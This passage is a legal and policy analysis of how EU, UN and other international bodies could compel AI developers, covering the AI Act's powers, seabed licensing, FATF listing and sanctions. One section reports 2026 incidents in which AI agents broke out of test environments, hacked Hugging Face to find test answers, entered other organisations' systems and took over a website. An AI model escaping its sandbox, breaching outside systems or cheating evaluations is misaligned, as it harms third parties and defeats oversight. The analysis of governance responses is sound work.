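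The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) in Paris supervises a smaller group of companies, including credit rating agencies, which assess how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. ESMA can inspect a rating agency, cancel its registration, or temporarily forbid it to issue ratings anywhere in the EU, which is in effect an order to pause the company's main product. ESMA's fines have been modest. In 2021 it fined five companies in the Moody's group a total of €3.7 million for failures in handling conflicts of interest.

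### How much discretion can an agency have?

EU law limits the powers that an institution can delegate to an agency, a rule that comes from *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority, the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, had left two private bodies to run a fund that evened out scrap iron prices, paid for by levies on steelmakers. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged a demand for payment, and the Court of Justice annulled it. The Court held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined tasks under its own supervision, but not wide discretion to make economic policy, because that would transfer responsibility to bodies that the treaty had not created.

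In Case C-270/12, Britain relied on *Meroni* to challenge ESMA's power under a 2012 regulation to ban short selling during a crisis. Short sellers sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. Britain argued that the regulation left ESMA too much discretion.

In January 2014 the Court upheld the power because the regulation defined it closely. ESMA may act only if a threat to the orderly functioning of financial markets or to the stability of the financial system crosses borders and national regulators have not dealt with it adequately. It must consult other bodies, consider whether a ban would harm the market disproportionately, and review any ban at least every three months. Companies can challenge a ban in court. The Court also noted that ESMA, unlike the bodies in *Meroni*, is a public agency created by EU legislation.

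*Meroni* would not bind a worldwide AI agency, because the agency's powers would come from a treaty, not an EU institution. But national courts and parliaments would probably have the same worry. The pause clause in the MIRI draft, for example, lets the technical body decide what is "worrisome". A clause modelled on the short-selling rules would list the grounds for a pause, such as a model copying itself out of its test environment. It would also allow an order only if the national regulator had failed to act, and the order would expire unless the agency renewed it. But a new kind of danger might not fit any of the listed grounds.

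The EU has also dealt with the problem by having a political institution quickly approve an agency's decision. In the early hours of 7 June 2017, the Single Resolution Board, the agency that handles failing banks, decided to sell Spain's Banco Popular to Santander for one euro. The Commission approved the decision the same morning, and Spain's own authority carried it out. Shareholders lost their whole investment. In 2024 the Court of Justice held that the decision became legally binding only with the Commission's approval. Similarly, an AI agency's technical staff could propose a pause and its member governments could approve it within hours, provided that no single government had a veto.

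### What could a worldwide agency copy?

These orders bind companies partly because of *direct effect*, the principle that people and companies can rely on EU law in national courts. The Court of Justice established it in *Van Gend en Loos* (1963), after a Dutch importer objected to paying a higher customs duty on a German chemical. Under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, regulations apply directly in every member state, and a decision binds those it names.

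An AI treaty could contain the same words, but their effect in each country would depend on its constitution. Britain, for example, needed the European Communities Act 1972 to make EU law part of British law. After that, the Commission could give orders to British companies without Parliament passing a new law each time. One implementing law could therefore let an AI agency give orders directly to companies in a country that does not normally apply treaties directly.

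A common court is also essential. If each country's judges could decide whether the agency's orders were valid, a developer would challenge them in the country with the most sympathetic judges. States could create a common court by treaty and let companies sue in it, as the seabed authority's members have done. The United States would be unlikely to accept one now. It blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeal body until the body stopped working in December 2019, even though WTO judges rule only on disputes between governments.

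Even the EU depends on national officials to collect its fines. Under Article 299, a national authority checks only that the Commission's decision is genuine, and the Commission can then enforce payment under that country's ordinary civil procedure. Only the Court of Justice can suspend enforcement. A worldwide agency could easily copy the clause, but it would still depend on governments to honour it against their own companies.

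The hardest condition to reproduce is governments' willingness to give up part of their sovereignty and not take it back. Britain took it back in 2020, when it left Euratom along with the EU. The European Commission issued a warning in 2006 to the operator of Sellafield, Britain's largest nuclear site, but no longer has any authority there.

A treaty can let an international body give orders directly to companies even in countries outside the EU, as it does in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Norway and Iceland joined the European Economic Area in 1994, and Liechtenstein in 1995. In return for their companies' access to the EU's single market, the three countries accepted a supervisory authority with competition powers like the European Commission's, a court to review its decisions, and a clause that makes its fines enforceable in their territory. In 2020 the authority fined the Norwegian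 telecoms company Telenor about €112 million. Norway's constitution requires a three-quarters majority in parliament to transfer powers like these, and parliament approved the agreement by 130 votes to 35.

In each case, governments accepted outside authority over their companies in return for something valuable. Norway wanted access to a market, and Euratom's founders wanted American uranium. The United States could make the same kind of offer today to countries that want its AI chips, but it is less clear what anyone could offer the United States. American developers depend on chips made in Taiwan with Dutch machines, but neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands is likely to cut off supplies to make the United States accept inspectors. Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence, and the Netherlands has so far mostly followed American policy on chip exports.

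## What can the European Commission order an AI developer to do?

The European Commission can order a Californian company to hand over documents about its AI models, give outside testers access to them and stop offering them in Europe. These powers come from the AI Act, an EU law adopted in 2024, and the Commission has held them since 2 August 2026. Because the Act is a regulation, the Commission can order companies directly, without going through national governments. No other supranational body can give AI developers such orders.

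*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes a system in which national authorities supervise most AI products and the Commission supervises general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Article 53 requires developers of these models to document them. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the level at which the MIRI draft bans training, has "systemic risk". Under Article 55, developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission counts loss of control among those risks, so its officials can ask developers about alignment.

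### From a request to a recall

The AI Office, the Commission department in charge of these models, prefers to start with informal technical discussions with the developer, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It uses its legal powers if those discussions are not enough.

Article 91 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lets the Commission request the documents the Act requires a developer to keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. That could include training logs and unpublished test results. The request must state its purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the whole system, because officials who don't know how a company trained a model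 cannot judge whether the company met its duties.

If the documents are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of 60 outside experts. It must first consult a board of member-state representatives but does not need their approval. The Commission can then demand access through an API (a connection that lets outside software use the model) or other technical means, including source code.

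Article 92 does not mention model weights, but Article 2 of the European Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), allows access to them, to the computers that host the model, and to the model's internal state while it runs. The rules took effect on 10 August. Officials may ask for at least as much access as the company gives its own employees. With access to the hosting computers, they could check that they were testing the model they had asked for, which any inspector working remotely would otherwise struggle to do.

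The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging of what the testers do. An international AI agency would want the same power so that it could keep its test questions secret.

None of these articles lets officials enter a building or question employees, as the Commission's competition inspectors can. The AI Office therefore depends on the company to hand over what it has. The office can punish a false answer, but it would often need a whistleblower to detect one.

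Article 93 comes closest to a pause order. The Commission can request that a developer comply with its basic duties, reduce a risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer that ignores a request. Only a request to reduce a risk requires an evaluation first. To request a withdrawal, the Commission has to show that the measure is necessary and appropriate. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding instead of taking further action.

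These powers concern models on the market. Article 93 does not mention stopping a training run, although the Commission might argue that reducing a risk sometimes requires it. A recall would achieve little if the company had already published the weights.

### An emergency power of uncertain origin

Under Article 5(3) of the procedural rules, the Commission can also order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do so only if a breach appears likely at first sight and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

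A developer could dispute whether the Commission was entitled to give itself this power, because the AI Act does not mention interim measures for general-purpose models. EU legislators expressly granted the power to order such measures in competition law and in the Digital Services Act, the 2022 law on online platforms. For general-purpose models, the power appears only in rules the Commission wrote under Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the AI Act, which authorise it to settle "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and fines. EU courts have held that implementing rules may fill in the details of a law but may not add to it.

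The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model without an evaluation, so the rules only set out a quick way to do it. That argument seems good for an order to keep a model off the market. It would be weaker if the Commission used Article 5(3) to order something Article 93 does not list, such as a halt to internal testing.

### Fines, hearings and secrets

Article 101 caps fines at 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, and €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. A developer can also be fined just for refusing to provide documents or access, or to take a measure the Commission requested.

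Article 101 is less clear about a developer that keeps refusing. It mentions "periodic penalty payments" in its rules for setting the amount, but has no clause on when the Commission may impose them or how large they can be. Under competition law, by contrast, the Commission can charge a company for each day of delay. A rich developer might choose to pay a single fine and withhold its weights, although the Commission could presumably make a new request and fine it again.

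Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows that the AI Act gives developers the procedural rights in Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on unsafe products. An authority must give reasons for an order and allow the company at least ten working days to respond. In an urgent case, it can issue the order first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the order.

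Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings. Under the procedural rules, the company has at least 21 days to reply, and the reply can be no longer than 50 pages, plus evidence. The company can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with other companies' secrets blacked out. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole unredacted file, apart from the Commission's internal papers, but they may not share it with their client. This arrangement would suit an AI agency, which may hold one developer's confidential test results as evidence against another.

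The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Developers can also ask it to annul other binding decisions under Article 263 of the EU's founding treaty. Unlike a challenge to a Euratom sanction, such a lawsuit does not automatically suspend the decision. A developer would have to persuade the judges to suspend a withdrawal order, and would normally lose its European sales until they did.

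Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials and outside experts to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only data that are strictly necessary, must secure them against hackers and must delete them once no longer needed. The developer can object to an expert who lacks independence, such as one who recently worked for a competitor, but the Commission decides. If officials leaked a developer's model weights, the company could sue the EU for damages. It would have to prove a serious breach and the resulting loss, whereas Congress eased the burden of proof for American chemical companies.

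### The first four months

Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests for information by 26 August. The requests were the Commission's first use of its new powers. Unlike the agency Belfield expects, the Commission can also question Chinese developers if they sell in Europe, though their answers may be harder to check.

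By then the Commission was discussing several incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* describes how the attack on Hugging Face began on 9 July, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could exploit software flaws. An agent found an unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages to the test environment, and used it to reach the internet. The models then broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions.

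Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. A setup error had left the test environment connected to the internet, and the models got in through weak passwords or unprotected entry points. Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before they became public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

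OpenAI also filed an incident report about a German website that its agents had taken over in the spring and turned into a bulletin board for other agents. A Commission spokesman said such reports must be precise about the measures a company plans to take, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*.

In October the Commission's AI Office went further and sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, because it considered the documents they had voluntarily supplied on the hacks insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Office's requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The scientific panel held a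 special meeting on loss of control on 9 October.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the inquiry as an investigation, but the Commission had not opened the formal proceedings that must precede a fine. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not opened proceedings as of 6 December.

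Officials have published no finding that either company broke the law. They also have limited staff for the work. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees were working on AI safety in June, according to Agence Europe.

### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

OpenAI and Anthropic have a serious argument that the AI Act does not cover the models that hacked Hugging Face, because those models were still in the laboratory. Article 2(8), in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on models before a company puts them on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research before their release, as SpringLex's *Article 2 Scope* shows. Recital 25, part of the Act's introductory explanation, states that the law should not undermine research. On this reading, the Act's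 duties begin when the developer puts the model on the market.

The exemption does not cover tests on a model that is already on sale, so part of the case could depend on when each model was released. It also excludes "testing in real world conditions", but that exclusion probably doesn't apply to attacking a real company's servers here. Article 3(57) defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and neither company intended its model to leave the test environment.

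A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* gave a broader reply. The official said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This makes sense as policy, because an attack does the same harm whether or not the model was on sale, but it is harder to find in the Act's text. The Act applies when a company supplies a model to the EU market, and a model that breaks into a server has not been supplied to anyone.

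Bloomberg's sources suggested a better argument, that the incidents could reveal a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55(1)(b) supports this argument because it requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from the "development" of those models, as well as from their sale and use. Developers must also notify the Commission when they know that they are developing such a model, which may be months before its release. These duties would have little effect if the Act covered nothing that happened before the first sale.

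The companies could answer that "development" refers to the history of a model they later sell. On this reading, a developer that released a model would have to show that it had managed the risks of building it, including any escape, but would have no such duty for a model it never released. This reading gives effect to both Article 55 and the exemption, and a court could well adopt it. If it did, the Commission's case would be strongest where OpenAI or Anthropic went on to sell the escaped model in Europe.

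Timing may cause the Commission as much trouble as the exemption. The duties in Article 55 have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine began only on 2 August 2026, after all the reported incidents. Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one in force at the time of the offence, and EU courts have applied that principle to competition fines. The Commission would therefore have a stronger case if it proved a failure that continued after 2 August 2026, such as inadequate test environments, or a misleading answer to its questions. Developers of models first sold before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

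### What can Brussels do about servers in California?

The Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes. Under Article 54, most developers based outside the EU must appoint a representative there, who keeps documents for the AI Office and answers its questions. But the representative does not hold the model weights and cannot make the developer's engineers abroad produce them.

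If the company cooperates, the Commission can test a model from Brussels over the internet without entering the data centre. If the company refuses, officials cannot seize the weights or question its American staff. They can impose a fine and ask national authorities to collect it from the company's assets in the EU, but a developer with few assets there might not pay.

A developer's best reason to obey is the prospect of losing its European customers. If a company with annual sales of €10 billion earns a fifth of them in the EU, the largest possible fine would cost it €300 million, but withdrawing its models would cost it €2 billion a year in sales. The Commission can enforce a withdrawal without taking action in California, because it can act against the distributors and business customers who supply the model in Europe.

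The United States could retaliate. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg warned that formal investigations could increase tensions. European businesses that had built their products on a withdrawn model would also complain. The Commission might then settle for commitments, even if its lawyers thought they could win an order.

Market access gives the Commission least influence over models that a company has not released. In the example of the California developer, the model that may be escaping control is still in training. The Commission could ask about the company's existing models and warn that it would keep the new one out of Europe until it had seen the test records, but it could not make the company stop the training run. The developer could also use the new model internally. The Act also covers AI systems that a company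 puts into service for its own use in the EU, so it might apply to a system built on the model if staff in Dublin used it, but not if only staff in San Francisco did.

The Commission faced this problem in May 2026, before its powers began, when it wanted access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Its officials planned to travel to San Francisco to ask for it, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). OpenAI had offered access to a cybersecurity model, and The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* observed that European regulators depended on what companies volunteered. Virkkunen expected access to become mandatory in August. It is now mandatory for models on sale in the EU, but a developer that keeps its most capable model off the European market can still make a strong case that it may refuse.

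## Can a contract, a market condition or a blacklist replace an order?

The European Commission can pressure a Californian developer mainly because the company wants to keep its European customers. Several international bodies rely on similar pressure because they have no general power to command companies. The International Seabed Authority controls access to minerals, other bodies audit countries and so influence who can trade with whom, and the UN Security Council can have a company cut off from most of the world economy.

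### Mining under licence

The International Seabed Authority controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction, where companies want to collect potato-sized nodules containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. Under Article 153 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (United Nations, 2025), a private company may mine there only if it has a contract with the authority and a member state sponsors it. In return, the company gets exclusive rights to an area and some assurance that the authority will not change the terms.

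A company that signs a contract with the International Seabed Authority accepts orders from an international body. Article 162(2)(w) of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets the authority's Council of 36 states issue emergency orders to suspend or adjust operations to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. Under the authority's rules on exploring for nodules, the Secretary-General can first impose temporary measures for up to 90 days or until the Council decides, whichever is sooner. If the company does not comply promptly, the Council must take the necessary measures itself or arrange for someone else to do so. This is probably the closest any worldwide body comes to a pause order against a private company, but the power is largely untested because nobody has yet mined the deep seabed commercially.

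Under Article 18 of Annex III, the authority can fine a company in proportion to its violation. It can suspend or end a contract only if the company has defied a final court decision, or has ignored warnings and committed serious, persistent and wilful violations. The authority must give the company a reasonable opportunity to go to court before carrying out any of these penalties, but emergency orders take effect without that delay. An AI treaty could sensibly copy this arrangement, so that a developer would have to stop a dangerous run immediately but would not pay a fine until judges had heard its case.

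That court is the Seabed Disputes Chamber, made up of eleven judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg. A mining company can argue there that the authority broke the contract or exceeded its powers, but Article 189 prevents the judges from replacing the authority's discretion with their own. Under Article 39 of Annex VI, each member state must enforce the Chamber's decisions as it would those of its own highest court. If the authority won a judgment against a company, it could therefore pursue that company's assets in about 170 countries.

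The sponsoring state has duties too. In 2008 Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, sponsored an application by the company Nauru Ocean Resources. Nauru then worried that it would have to pay if the company damaged the ocean, and the authority's Council asked the Chamber for advice.

The Chamber replied in February 2011 that a sponsor must make a serious effort to ensure that the company complies, but need not guarantee that it will. The sponsor has to pass laws and supervise the company, and a private agreement with the company is not enough. The sponsor owes compensation only if it neglected these duties and the neglect caused the damage. The Chamber held poor countries to broadly the same standard as rich ones, since companies might otherwise look for sponsors "of convenience". Under a similar rule for AI, a government could be liable for an accident if it had no law on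 training runs, but not if it had a reasonable law that the developer evaded.

### How The Metals Company found another licence

Nauru Ocean Resources received its exploration contract in 2011 and now belongs to The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. The authority had not finished its rules for commercial mining by early 2025, when the firm turned to American law instead, according to Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026). The United States has never joined the Convention and regards mining in international waters as a freedom of the high seas. Under a 1980 statute, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, it licenses its own citizens and companies to mine there, so The Metals Company needed only an American subsidiary to apply.

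The subsidiary applied in April 2025 to mine about 25,000 km² of the Pacific, including seabed that the authority had already assigned to Nauru Ocean Resources. In 2026 it enlarged the area to about 65,000 km², according to Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) found on 28 April that the application met all the legal requirements.

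Conservation groups sued NOAA on 30 September over its certification of an exploration application, arguing that the agency had not let the public see the relevant documents (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). In November The Metals Company still had no American permission to mine, but it said it expected NOAA to decide by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). Others are taking the same route, including Deep Sea Minerals Corp., which has cleared an early stage of NOAA's review (Schuler, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, 2026).

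The authority's members can still hinder The Metals Company. Article 137 of the Convention forbids them to recognise mining rights acquired outside its rules, and the company has relied on a ship operator based in Switzerland and a smelter in Japan, both of which are members. In July 2025 the Council also asked its technical commission to examine whether contractors were meeting their obligations. But cancelling a contract is a weak threat once another government has offered the company the same minerals.

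An AI agency would have less to bargain with than a seabed regulator. A seabed miner needs someone to recognise its claim to a site, or a rival could collect the same nodules. A developer can train a model in its own data centre without such recognition, so it would have no reason to sign a contract with the agency unless the agency could offer or withhold something else.

### Auditing countries instead of companies

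Aviation and shipping bodies put pressure on companies through their governments. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines, but it cannot ground a plane, so national regulators impose the penalties. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration decided that Mexico's oversight fell below ICAO standards. Until September 2023, Mexican airlines could keep their existing US routes but could not add new ones, regardless of how safe each airline was.

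The International Maritime Organization similarly audits countries' supervision of their shipping. If a country falls short, other countries may detain its ships or refuse them entry to port. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* recommends aviation as a model for AI because its rules have adapted from propeller planes to jets that land themselves, while the industry has grown to five billion passengers a year. But an AI developer, unlike an airline, can serve foreign customers without sending anything physical across a border for another government to inspect.

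Finance may be a closer comparison. Shlomit Wagman chaired a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, Wagman (2026) argues that AI developers are more like banks than nuclear programmes, because banks and developers are private, compete across borders and can cause harm that no single institution can contain.

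The G7 created the FATF in 1989 through a short paragraph in a summit declaration rather than a treaty. Officials from other governments assess a country's laws and whether they work in practice, and the FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey" list or, in the worst cases, a "black" one. Members must make their banks check transactions with blacklisted countries more closely. A bank that mishandles a risky customer can face billions in fines and lose its access to dollar payments, so many banks stop doing business in those countries. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

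This pressure has been much more effective at changing laws than at changing how companies behave. In 2022 the FATF reported that 76% of countries had satisfactorily put its standards into law, up from 36% a decade earlier. But 97% of the countries it had assessed received a low or moderate rating for preventing money laundering and terrorist financing in the private sector. An AI agency that copied the FATF could get most countries to pass excellent laws and still know little about what developers were doing.

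The Basel Committee, where central banks and regulators agree how much capital banks should hold against losses, has no blacklist and relies on peer pressure. In December 2014 it graded the EU's rules "materially non-compliant", but the EU kept several of the disputed rules and no country closed its markets to European banks in response. Publishing a bad grade may therefore achieve little against a large economy unless the grade carries a penalty.

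### Would certification reach the developer?

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes imposing that penalty through trade. An International AI Organization would certify countries. To qualify, a country might have to license models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. National regulators would deal with the companies, partly to keep company secrets from foreign inspectors. But a country without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies.

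Certified countries would refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. In a stricter version of the plan, a country would have to write these bans into its own law before it could be certified. Governments often fail to punish a powerful country because each would rather leave the job to someone else. Here the punishment would begin automatically, and governments would have to agree to stop it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a key country left, others might abandon the ban as well. As evidence that trade penalties work, they cite a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties with such provisions were more likely to achieve their aims.

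Import bans would be hard to apply to software. A customs officer cannot tell whether engineers used an uncertified American model to design a German car, so the importing country would have to rely on companies' records. It would also have to justify the ban under world trade rules, which have exceptions for measures necessary to protect human life and for national security.

A more basic problem is that certification applies to the country rather than the developer. If the United States were not certified, a developer in California would lose foreign customers even if it opened its weights and test records to anyone who asked, because only the US government could fix the problem. If the United States were certified, the organisation could respond to one suspicious training run only by threatening the whole country's trade, which would be far out of proportion. Certification could push governments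 to create regulators that can order a pause, but it could not replace the order.

Conditions on individual companies would avoid this problem. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a Project Syndicate commentary in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil join EU members in opening their markets only to companies that accept testing before release and independent audits. A careful developer could then keep its customers even if its own government did nothing. But like the EU's AI Act, the scheme would put little pressure on a developer that kept its most capable model for internal use.

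### Trager's case for a financial-style board

Robert Trager, an Oxford researcher and the lead author of the 2023 proposal, revived the idea in *Foreign Affairs* in December 2026. Trager (2026) sees little chance of a binding treaty at present and proposes a standards body that governments could create by declaration within months, much as the G7 created the FATF. Its standards might ban models that pose serious biological risks, require outside safety evaluations, and allow AI to develop its own successors only if it is strictly supervised and someone can stop it.

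The body would have no inspectors of its own. Trager points out that it would not need them to find out whether the United States requires companies to report incidents, because it could read American laws and executive orders. But the FATF's ratings show that a country can have the required laws and still get poor results. Trager's answer is to get information from developers that agree to share it and from the companies that supply computing power. *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, a summary on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, describes a version in which the suppliers would analyse activity on their systems and report violations, as banks report suspicious payments. This could reveal an undeclared training run in a rented data centre. It would work less well for a developer that owns its chips, since the company would be reporting on itself.

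The penalties Trager proposes rely on the chip supply chain. The Netherlands could refuse to send its chipmaking machines to a listed country, and Germany and South Korea could withhold optical equipment and memory chips, respectively. Countries that met the standards would get better access to advanced models and computing power.

Like Taiwan, these governments would be reluctant to cut off the United States. The FATF's threats work because banks everywhere need dollars and because the United States, the country with the most economic power, has usually supported enforcement. An AI body might have to enforce its rules against the United States.

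Trager would offer the United States and China, which hold more than four-fifths of the world's AI computing power, permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus. The rules would still apply to them, but each could presumably block its own addition to the list, much as each could veto decisions under the MIRI draft. Trager thinks the body would be worth creating even without them, because American and Chinese companies would follow its rules to keep their customers in Europe, India, Japan and the Gulf. He accepts that the body could not match nuclear inspections or stop secret government programmes without chip tracking and visits to data centres.

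### Blacklisting a company at the United Nations

The UN Security Council can require every UN member to cut economic ties with a specific company. The Council must first find a threat to the peace under Article 39 of the UN Charter. In 2014 it used that phrase for the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, so it could probably do the same for an AI system that had escaped human control. Article 41 then lets the Council order measures short of armed force, such as breaking off economic relations, and Article 25 obliges members to carry them out.

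The Council can name a target in a resolution or leave the choice to a sanctions committee made up of all fifteen Council members. A government proposes a name to the committee and explains why it belongs on the list, and the committee normally adds it if no member objects by a deadline. This can happen quickly. North Korea launched a long-range rocket on 5 April 2009, and by 24 April a committee had listed the Korea Mining Development Trading Corporation, the country's main arms dealer.

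A listing obliges governments to freeze the company's assets and to stop people in their territory from supplying it with money or other resources, but it does not order the company itself to do anything. Governments carry out these measures under their own laws. In the United States, for example, the United Nations Participation Act of 1945 lets the President apply the Security Council's economic measures to Americans. This is still the indirect route, but states have much less room to choose whom to act against and how.

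For a developer, a listing could be worse than a fine. Its bank would not be allowed to pay its electricity bill, its chip supplier would not be allowed to deliver, and its cloud provider would have to close its account. A large training run would probably stop within weeks. But a freeze is a poor way to obtain test records or model weights, and it might leave nobody paid to look after a dangerous model. It also depends on governments watching for evasion. The North Korean arms dealer kept working abroad for years after its listing, and in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions on North Korea.

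A Security Council resolution needs nine votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. The United States could therefore protect the developer in California, and France could protect Mistral. An Emirati or South Korean developer would need one of the five to use its veto on the developer's behalf. In a sanctions committee that works by consensus, any of the fifteen members can block a listing. These rules can also make it hard to get off a list, since one permanent member can veto a resolution to lift the sanctions. The lack of a court to hear complaints about listings led to the *Kadi* litigation in Europe.

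Governments got around the Security Council veto in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Under Resolution 2231, if a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution and so bring the sanctions back. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four votes, and they returned in September, although Russia and China deny that their return was valid.

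An AI treaty could use the same device, backed by a Council resolution. Like the trade bans in the 2023 proposal, sanctions would follow automatically if a company refused to admit inspectors, unless the Council voted to stop them. But the United States and China would have to give up their protection before they knew whose company would be the first to refuse.

### Speed, coverage and exit

| Method | Speed | Coverage | Ease of exit |
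| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seabed contract | Emergency measures can start immediately, but penalties wait for the courts | Companies that have signed | Easy if a non-member offers a similar licence |
| Certification or grey list | Audits and reforms usually take months or years | Every company in a country, careful or not | A country can stay out, at the cost of trade |
| Security Council listing | Days or weeks if governments agree | Any company without a protector on the Council | The company stays listed until governments remove it |

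Unlike a market condition or a blacklist, a contract could let an agency give a precise order about a single training run and inspect that run. The developer could withdraw from the contract, but trade controls could discourage this. Countries that make advanced chips, or the machines that produce them, could allow large chip sales only to developers that had signed a contract with the agency. The contract would set the terms for inspections and pauses in training, and a developer that broke it would lose its supply of new chips.

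The seabed authority has no comparable leverage over The Metals Company, because a mining firm can buy ships and equipment without its approval. But a chip embargo takes effect slowly. The developer in California already has the chips for the run that worries the agency, and could finish it before needing to buy more.

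## Could a court enforce the agency's order?

A court could stop the California developer's training run much sooner than a chip embargo could. The agency might have its own judges or rely on those in the country where the developer works. International criminal tribunals have ordered private individuals to testify and hand over evidence, but they usually need national authorities to deal with anyone who refuses.

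### Can international judges give orders to private people?

In 1997, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) had to decide whom it could order to produce documents. It was preparing to try Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general accused of war crimes, and a judge had issued subpoenas, which are orders backed by a threat of punishment, for documents from Croatia and its defence minister. Croatia replied that the tribunal had jurisdiction over individuals, not states. On 29 October, the appeal judges unanimously quashed both subpoenas but left the prosecutor free to seek a binding order against Croatia alone, according to the ICTY's *Subpoena issue* (1997).

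The judges reasoned that the ICTY could not subpoena a state because it could not punish one, but that it could still give a state a binding order. The UN Security Council had set up the tribunal under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to the peace, and Article 29 of the tribunal's Statute required every UN member to comply with its orders. If a state disobeyed, the tribunal could make a formal finding and report it to the Council, which would decide on any sanctions. The tribunal had already reported failures to cooperate five times, and the Council had normally responded with a statement.

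The tribunal could not give orders to officials either. An official who holds documents as part of the job is acting for the state, so the tribunal had to direct its order to the state, which could choose who would carry it out. If a national AI safety institute held a developer's test results, an agency with the same powers would have to request them from the government rather than order the institute's director to hand them over.

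Private individuals had no such protection. The Statute did not mention subpoenas, but it let the prosecutor question witnesses and let judges issue whatever orders a trial required. The appeal judges inferred from these provisions and the tribunal's purpose that it could summon private people, demand their documents and punish refusal as contempt, in their absence if necessary.

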